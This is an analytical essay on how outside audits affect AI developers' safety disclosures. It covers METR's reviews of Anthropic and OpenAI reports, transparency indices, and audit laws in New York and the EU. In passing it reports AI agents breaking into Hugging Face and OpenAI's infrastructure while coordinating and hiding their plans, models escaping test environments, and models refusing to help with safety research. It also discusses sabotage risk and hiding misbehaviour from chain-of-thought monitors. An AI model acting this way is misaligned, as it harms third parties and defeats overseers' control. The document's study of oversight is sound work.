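A fairer comparison would take a random sample of models and topics and score what the developer and outsiders had each published, with a 0 for either side if it had published nothing. Even then, it would compare different authors rather than show what a developer's own report would contain after an auditor had read the draft. A paper on bias by university researchers, for example, shows what people can write when they devote a whole study to one topic. Reuel and colleagues also excluded the work that most resembles an audit, the evaluations that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute carried out in cooperation with developers. They looked at these evaluations but left them out because they covered subjects such as biosecurity.

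The study is more useful for showing where an audit could help. Outsiders can and often do test a finished model for bias without the developer's permission, but only the developer can say with authority where its data came from, what the model cost or how it treats its data workers. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that they give such disclosures low priority unless the information helps sell the product or satisfies a legal requirement. An auditor with access to internal records could check these subjects, whereas another bias test would mostly repeat outsiders' work.

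### Scores of frameworks and safety practices

SaferAI, a nonprofit research organization, rates developers' safety frameworks on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Risk governance includes independent oversight, so a developer can score higher by promising an audit. Because the ratings are based on written policies, a developer could receive this credit without ever hiring an auditor.

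The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess practices as well as policies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. On a scale up to 4.3, Anthropic scored highest overall, at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Mistral scored lowest, at 0.33. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

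One indicator records whether a developer commissions independent experts to check the accuracy of its tests for dangerous capabilities and its interpretation of the results. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". The effect of such reviews can't be estimated from a sample in which no company is recorded as having one.

The entry may be too harsh on Anthropic, since METR reviewed one of its sabotage risk reports in 2025. The indicator probably doesn't count that review because it covers one model per company, in Anthropic's case Claude Opus 4.7, and relies on that model's documents rather than the company's risk reports.

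Companies differ more on a neighbouring indicator, whether outsiders tested the model before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described such tests and average 2.07 overall, while the other five companies described none and average 0.64. This comparison is also circular, because the tests count towards the grade for risk assessment. The experts chose their own weights within each area, so a researcher can exclude this indicator only by dropping the whole area. Averaging the published letter grades for the remaining five areas gives 1.89 for the four companies and 0.46 for the others, a gap of 1.42 compared with 1.43 before.

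The gap barely changes because these four companies score better in almost every area, including governance, which covers their legal structure and protection of whistleblowers. Outside tests of a model for dangerous biological knowledge could hardly have improved its developer's whistleblowing policy, so the selection effect is a much more plausible explanation.

Cooperation with the scorers follows the same pattern. The five of the nine companies that answered the institute's questionnaire have the five highest scores, though answering is itself one of the indicators.

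### How large an effect could 13 companies reveal?

Even if a researcher assigned audits at random, removed the circular indicators and scored the companies perfectly, thirteen companies might still be too few to detect an audit's effect. Their scores in the 2025 Transparency Index have a standard deviation of 24.1 points, and the researcher would have to distinguish the effect from differences of that size.

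The smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is roughly

δ = (t₁ + t₂) × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of audited and unaudited companies. The value t₁ sets how strict the test is, and t₂ sets how often it should detect a real effect. With 13 companies, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, t₁ is 2.20 and t₂ is 0.88. If six companies have audits and seven do not, δ is 3.08 × 24.1 × 0.556, or about 41 points.

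The study could therefore be expected to detect an audit's effect only if the audit raised a company's score by at least the gap between Meta and Writer. IBM's exceptional score explains only part of this, since without IBM the effect would still have to be about 33 points. Using each company's year-to-year change instead does not help, because the eight changes that Wan and colleagues publish, from IBM's gain of 31 to Mistral's loss of 37, have a standard deviation of 22 points, almost as large as that of the scores themselves.

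The gap of 25 points between companies that name contracted evaluators and those that do not just misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With six companies in one group and seven in the other, only gaps of 29 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true effect of an audit were 10 points, any significant estimate in the right direction would therefore be at least about three times too large.

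Smaller effects need far more companies, because halving the effect quadruples the number required.

| True effect of an audit | Companies needed, half of them audited |
|---|---|
| 40 points | about 14 |
| 20 points | about 48 |
| 10 points | about 185 |
| 5 points | about 730 |

An audit of safety claims would probably raise the total by less than 10 points, because only ten of the indicators cover the model's risks and the measures against them. OpenAI already has seven of those ten points, so an audit that filled every gap would add three. The average company would gain 6.5 points, and detecting a gain of that size would take a study of about 430 companies. Scoring only the safety indicators would remove much of the irrelevant variation, but ten yes-or-no questions would capture little of any improvement in detail and none in accuracy.

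Comparing two versions of the same document avoids most of this difficulty, because the differences between companies cancel out. If auditors reviewed one draft from each of 13 developers, and the change in score from draft to final text had a standard deviation of 5 points, the study could reliably detect an average improvement of about 4 points. That is a tenth of the difference in scores it would need if it compared different companies.

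## What changed when outsiders reviewed AI developers' reports

Outside reviewers have read drafts of some AI developers' safety reports and then published accounts of what the developer changed. These accounts compare earlier and later versions of a report, which ratings of finished reports don't do. Only a handful exist, all about Anthropic or OpenAI, and METR wrote nearly all of them.

### Usual practice and the four assurance levels

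Most outside assessments do not include a review of the developer's draft report. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators get the same access to a model as ordinary users. Some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers cannot ask them for details, and many leave out the evaluators' methods. Evaluators mostly test models and seldom look at how the company manages risk, and companies often update a system without asking them to reassess it.

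Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organization. Auditors at levels 3 and 4 would take still less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

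Level 1 is the best that current practice offers, and most existing assessments fall below it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, but the rating is not very flattering, since level 1 is the lowest of four. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's reports used similar evidence, mainly private drafts and written answers, and probably belong at level 1 too.

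### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own. They released the report on October 28 with an internal review and one by METR.

METR started its official review on August 20 with an unredacted draft. It also read a draft of the internal review and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI that summer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

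One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it out while still misbehaving, and anyone who monitors the text will miss the misbehavior. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised sections of the report.

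This is the clearest published case of a review making a developer's report more accurate. The sequence of events ties the correction to METR's question, and comparing audited and unaudited companies could never establish that link. But METR learned of the mistake only because Anthropic investigated and reported what it found. METR also tried to verify the checklist answers by privately interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, who did not substantially contradict the company. Anthropic's answers remain unpublished.

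An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. "Significant" issues create real doubt about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion. The total fell by 11, but Anthropic probably dealt with more problems than that, since some of the final 12 were new and METR had raised others outside the review. A few METR staff had also commented informally on even earlier drafts.

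Anthropic left some significant issues in place. Its report does not explain how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models. METR thought this could matter a good deal, because current models might be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low.

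### Answers that stay private

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic a draft of the review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from the review, which left six significant and nine minor ones.

One of the removed issues was about where dangerous goals might come from. Anthropic had argued mainly that reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, was unlikely to produce them. METR objected that they could also arise in earlier stages. The other removed issue was a request for clearer, testable statements of the capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Both issues concern the argument, so an index that counts topics would hardly register them.

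METR objected to how Anthropic reported a staff survey, but this did not lead to a change. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. According to the model's system card, three had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the wording somewhat overstated the result, and that being singled out for a follow-up might have put pressure on the five. Zero may be correct for the final answers, but someone who read only the risk report would not know about the original ones.

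Anthropic also settled some objections without changing its report. For example, it had written that the new model was much less inclined than earlier ones to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR wanted to know why before giving the claim much weight. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the objection, but the public still doesn't know the cause. Exchanges like this make METR more confident, and so perhaps its readers too, but they don't add coverage or detail to the report.

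A developer's private answer to a reviewer can also expose an error. Anthropic had reported the model's score on a test of whether it could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. METR made all this public in its review.

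A fix made in one report may also be missing from the next. The 2025 report said its conclusion held only if no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. The 2026 report dropped that condition. METR asked for it to be restored, but it was still missing on March 3.

In May 2026 METR published its review of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a survey as a "no". Its larger complaint was that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because so few people had taken part.

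METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It judged the chapter's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had nothing else to go on. METR's confidence in the case of the Opus 4.6 report also rested partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident, which was evidence that nobody could have had when deciding whether to release the model.

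### Counting recommendations on gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether an attacker could push it past OpenAI's "High" risk threshold. OpenAI invited METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the research paper, unpublished details of the training data and the results of a trial run on another model, and had an hour to ask the paper's authors questions.

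OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It gave readers better evidence by replacing an out-of-date virology test and adding a test of laboratory troubleshooting whose questions the model could not have seen in training. Other changes affected only the write-up and made existing evidence easier to interpret, such as explaining who the human experts were and how often the model had failed because it refused to answer.

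In the model card, OpenAI also explains why it declined three urgent recommendations. One was to remove a test called ProtocolQA from the criteria for judging risk, because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. That seems reasonable, so a lower adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean a developer responded worse. Readers can at least judge OpenAI's reasons, which they couldn't do if it had written only that outside experts had "provided feedback".

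OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows 8 (METR, 2025). The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI listed the criteria among the things it had clarified, but METR considered the request only partially met, because OpenAI described its decision as holistic and later mentioned internal thresholds that it would not share. This may have been the most important request for readers, because without the threshold they can't tell whether the model fell just short of it or far below it.

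The totals are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made 5. But METR marked 6 of its recommendations as highly urgent and OpenAI counted 12 in total, so the other reviewers would have had to make 6 highly urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or labelled their urgency differently. Its 50% adoption rate is therefore a rough figure, and if another developer reported 70%, the difference might come only from how it counted.

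OpenAI also set the scope of the review. Recommendations were in scope only if the company could carry them out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and required one material edit. It asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, because it treats drafts as confidential. Other researchers would need to know those differences to measure what a review had changed.

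### Tests by governments and by a competitor

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, a small but growing number of collaborations with government institutes have involved deeper access than usual, such as access to a model's chain of thought or to internal documents. Because these institutes are publicly funded, they don't depend on fees from developers, but they still need developers to cooperate.

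Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report mentions that earlier models' refusals to help with safety research were especially common in the UK institute's tests. But the published report doesn't show what the draft said beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's work also led to a correction.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues list among promising recent developments. A competitor has the skills and computing power for demanding tests. It also has a commercial interest in finding faults, but perhaps a reason to go easy on a company that is testing its models in return. Neither company was auditing the other's system cards. The main effect on disclosure was to give readers a second account of each system to compare with the developer's.

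### Access, payment and control of publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models. Some decline, and payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Accenture, a consulting firm whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies.

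Time can limit a review as much as access does. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that independent evaluations often need at least 20. NPR found this in SecureBio's disclosure. A reader who saw only SecureBio's name in a system card would not know how little time it had.

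OpenAI's published contract excerpts require assessors to get its written approval before they publish. The excerpts also define the contract's terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Assessors make mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct them. But a company could treat an unwelcome judgement as a factual error.

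Even for a single reviewer such as METR, the terms can differ greatly between projects. In its cross-company *Frontier Risk Report*, METR noted that participating companies had no right to approve the publication. The two most recent projects in the table took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express) describes one, an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (The Straits Times) describes the other, a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

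| Project | What METR could see | Limits the developer set |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Unredacted draft, internal review, written and spoken answers | Anthropic reviewed METR's text and changed nothing |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Draft paper, details of training data, transcripts | OpenAI set the scope, approved the text and required one edit |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, early 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could redact or veto; METR reworded one point |
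| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Non-public information from four companies | The companies could not block publication |
| Hugging Face investigation, summer 2026 | More than 1,000 transcripts, over six days at OpenAI's offices | OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of a two-month incident |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, summer 2026 | Internal code and documents, and some technical staff | METR could publish only a broad summary and could not say what OpenAI had redacted |

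Reviewers with deeper access did not have more freedom to publish. In the monitoring pilot, METR and its partner Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, saw much of OpenAI's internal systems, but the public has not seen the 61-page report they gave the company. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw less but could tell readers about any redactions. METR said in March 2026 that it wanted to move away from general veto rights, but Anthropic still had a general veto over METR's review of the misalignment chapter in its August report.

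The Hugging Face investigation illustrates how scope affects what readers learn. METR's 91-page report revealed new details about how the agents had coordinated and hidden their plans. OpenAI released its own 38-page report at the same time, covering the full two months in less depth. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told reporters that the outside investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said the team had learned how the agents organized themselves only on its last day in the building. With a few days less, METR would presumably have published an equally confident report without this finding.

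### Reviews that nobody sees

Where a developer can block publication, the published reviews may not be typical. Suppose half of all reviews are unfavourable, and the developer lets nine in ten favourable reviews be published but only three in ten unfavourable ones. Three-quarters of the published reviews will then be favourable. An outsider who treated them as a fair sample would overrate developers' reports.

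Anthropic let METR publish its view that the February report's evidence was inadequate, so developers have not blocked all criticism. Throughout the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the review was taking place. If Anthropic had vetoed publication, people would have noticed the missing document and drawn their own conclusions, much as Grossman's buyers do when a box has no label. This protects against suppression only when outsiders know about the review.

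A veto also doesn't change the fact that Anthropic revised its account of chain-of-thought training and OpenAI added a test. The published cases are good evidence that a review can improve a developer's report when the developer wants the review. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, and almost no evidence about developers that have never invited a reviewer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

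Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. The company suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing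 messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

The researchers deny sharing any confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he did it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, who denies being the source of any leak. Wang said she was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email.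 She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened a sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and may have legal reasons for not describing an employee's misconduct. But the effect on candour doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If employees don't know which conversations got their colleagues fired, the cautious ones will tell an auditor less than the rules allow. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are parties to the dispute,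 and nobody has measured the effect independently. OpenAI says it remains committed to working with outside evaluators.

Readers of a published review would struggle to tell whether employees had withheld information from the auditor. METR's private interviews in 2025 were meant to catch a company misdescribing its own practices, but they only work if employees speak freely. An auditor who hears less will find fewer errors, and a short list of errors makes the company's report look good.

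Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors, and Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR contains one. METR staff get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic's employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. Staff can follow this rule without guessing, but it also keeps information about architectures from METR, and the researchers OpenAI fired had worried most about new architectures that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

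## Audits that AI developers have pledged or must undergo by law

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to the outside reviews of their reports. Six American companies have pledged to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Two older laws already require audits, one for hiring software in New York City and one for large online platforms in the European Union, and both have been in force long enough to produce results.

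### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary on its website. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Federal regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

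For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as if looking for a job. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the hiring tool. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

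The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. An employer that posted no audit might therefore have had no such tool, considered its tool exempt, or broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Dye's model of disclosure predicts this kind of silence. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

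The audits that employers posted were very favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall short of that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post it. Those clients had a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, and the damages could far exceed the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* cannot show how often employers withheld audits, but the posted ratios are consistent with employers publishing mostly good results.

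Some of the published ratios may also be misleading, even if the auditor's arithmetic is correct. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits lacked data on some applicants' sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men, 50 of 100 women, and 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. The auditor would report a ratio of 0.83 between the women's rate and the men's. If all the applicants who did not state their sex were women, the true ratio would be 0.67.

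New York City's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In addition, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency. A low number of complaints or recorded violations was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

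Enforcement may now become stricter. The city plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help it build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). If more employers post audits in 2027, stricter enforcement may be the reason. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, leaves out bias audits and relies on notices to applicants and employees, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

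### Large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include publishing reports on how it moderates content. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the company must then publish the audit report. The act is a better guide than Local Law 144 to how audits affect disclosure, because the auditor compares the company's public statements with its internal data.

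*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 audits from the first round, which companies published in 2024. Twelve services fully met the basic requirements for a transparency report, and most of the others left something out. For example, Facebook and Instagram did not report when they had restricted users' ability to earn money, and X gave no error rates for its automated moderation.

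Some of the published figures were wrong. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those in the report. Booking.com had misstated how many orders about illegal or unsafe products it received from governments. LinkedIn had documented its systems so poorly that its auditor could not reach a conclusion. These findings are more direct evidence of inaccuracy than counts of restatements, because the auditors could see the underlying records. But the auditors checked reports that were already public, so readers could already have seen the errors. Few auditors systematically compared the reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions, which might have exposed more errors.

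KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and finds that the share of negative opinions across all duties fell from 11% to 6% in a year. For the basic transparency report, the share fell from roughly 31% to 22%.

The second change amounts to about one service. Zornetta's table shows six of 19 services falling wholly or partly short in the first round, close to KPMG's 31%, and 22% of the 23 services in the second round is five. One of the original six was X, which changed auditors and then received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round. X alone could account for the difference. The two rounds also do not cover the same companies, because four of the 23 services were being audited for the first time. Auditors were still finding figures in transparency reports that did not match the internal data.

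Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes how X changed auditors. In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as those from its recommendation algorithm. No other auditor gave a negative opinion on these duties. X declined to follow FTI's advice, saying that the European Commission was still investigating and might reach different conclusions. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to do this.

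X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to do so from time to time, but the change replaced a critical opinion with no opinion. FTI had also found in X's favor on one issue, concluding that X gave outside researchers the access to data that the act requires, while the Commission preliminarily found the opposite, according to Zornetta.

It is harder to tell whether the platforms' reports on systemic risk improved. First-round auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process for assessing risks, not whether it had assessed them well. Albert found that at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature should trigger a fresh risk assessment, but none of the three said that the company should have carried one out for a particular feature. KPMG reports that in the second round, most companies had a general framework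 for assessing risk and auditors asked for better documentation. These are the kind of paperwork improvements Power warned about, and readers may not learn anything more about the risks from them.

### What AI developers have agreed to

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It has four parts: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the auditor's reports. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

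The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves.

At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist. The White House said that day that the auditor would monitor "model safety", which is broader than the accord's wording. The scope of the first audits may therefore vary between companies.

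None of the four commitments calls for the auditor to read a system card or for the company to publish the auditor's findings. An audit can therefore succeed by the accord's standards without affecting disclosure. Suppose a developer states in its system card that it monitors its AI agents for attempts to break into other computers. The auditor plants 50 such attempts, and the monitor catches 30. The auditor tells the board committee, the company repairs the monitor, and in a second test it catches 48.

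The company is now safer, but the sentence in its system card was true before the audit and remains true. The card's coverage, detail and accuracy have not changed, and readers never see either detection rate. The card may still gain credibility if the company announces that it has an auditor. OpenAI's monitoring pilot with METR and Redwood Research was similar in this respect.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to let independent outsiders test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developers send a full report to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

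California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an audit. Large developers must state in their transparency reports how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they can comply by stating that none did. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to be accurate even without an audit. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports and does not require audits either.

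| Rule | What the outsider checks | Does the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | How a hiring tool treats different groups | Yes, a summary |
| Digital Services Act | The company's compliance, including its published reports | Yes, apart from confidential details |
| White House accord | Internal controls, monitoring and detection | Only if the company chooses |
| EU code of practice | Models | A summary, where necessary |
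| SB 53 | No compulsory audit | The developer states how far outsiders took part |
| RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | Not applicable |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes provisions on transparency and independent verification. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), it would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That could suspend at least parts of the California and New York laws.

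### Supporters and critics of the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the companies' technology. That is a prediction about credibility, and Meta gains if it comes true. A better argument for the accord is that developers have mostly tested their own safeguards until now. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, so it makes sense to have someone else check the controls first, even if the companies' reports don't change.

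Trump described the accord's approach as corporate "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with a June order for the government itself to examine frontier models before release, if developers agree. Under the accord, each company can apparently choose its own auditor and replace one it finds too critical, as X did.

Secrecy is another objection. Three weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework for the government reviews. The letter was not about the accord, but its argument applies there too, because outsiders cannot judge how useful a check is without knowing its terms.

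Some of the people who comment on audits also sell them. Six companies need an auditor by the end of December, so an accounting firm that praises the accord may be hoping for a contract. KPMG, which audited three of the 19 services in the first European round, has a commercial interest in its finding that results are steadily improving, though anyone can check its figures against the published audits. Law firms, by contrast, have an incentive to stress the risk of enforcement. DLA Piper, for example, suggests that New York employers consider a confidential review of their bias audits by outside lawyers.

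Existing business ties could also affect the audits. Many of the accounting firms that audited European platforms already had relationships with them, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. An AI developer that hired its usual accounting firm would get an auditor that knew the company but would lose more business if the relationship ended.

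### Comparisons that the new dates allow

The simplest study would score the signatories' system cards from before and after December 31, 2026, the deadline for hiring auditors. The main difficulty would be separating the auditors' effect from that of other changes made around the same time. The accord also requires an internal team and a board committee, either of which could improve a report without an auditor's help, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect the day after the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside reviewers, so the deadline may affect them less than it affects Meta or xAI. Researchers would need to start saving copies of the cards now. In New York, employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, and Gerchick and colleagues could study the earlier versions only because they had archived them.

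Comparing signatories with other developers would account for industry-wide changes, but the signatories started with lower scores. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the five signatories included averaged 33 points and the other eight companies averaged 45. A researcher who looked only at scores from 2027 might mistake this existing gap for harm done by the accord.

Comparing how much each group's scores change is better, as with the laws on assurance. The main confounder would then be anything that affected only the signatories, such as political pressure after their models broke into other companies' systems. The earlier sample-size calculation implies that a comparison of thirteen companies could detect only a very large effect.

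European platforms offer a larger sample. The Digital Services Act requires both large and smaller platforms to publish transparency reports, but only those with at least 45 million users need an audit, so researchers could compare platforms above and below that threshold. Platforms above it must also report every six months and in more detail, so their reports might be better for reasons other than the audit. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by scoring only the items that both groups have to report.

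Researchers can compare audited and unaudited claims within a single document, without needing a second company. If an auditor checks a system card's claims about cybersecurity but not those about biology, researchers can see which claims the developer later has to correct. The main confounder, as with partly assured company reports, is that the developer may have picked its strongest claims for the audit. The auditor could prevent this by selecting claims at random after the developer has finished its draft. Comparing the parts of a European platform's report that received an opinion with those where the auditor withheld one would be misleading, because auditors often withhold opinions where the Commission already suspects a problem.

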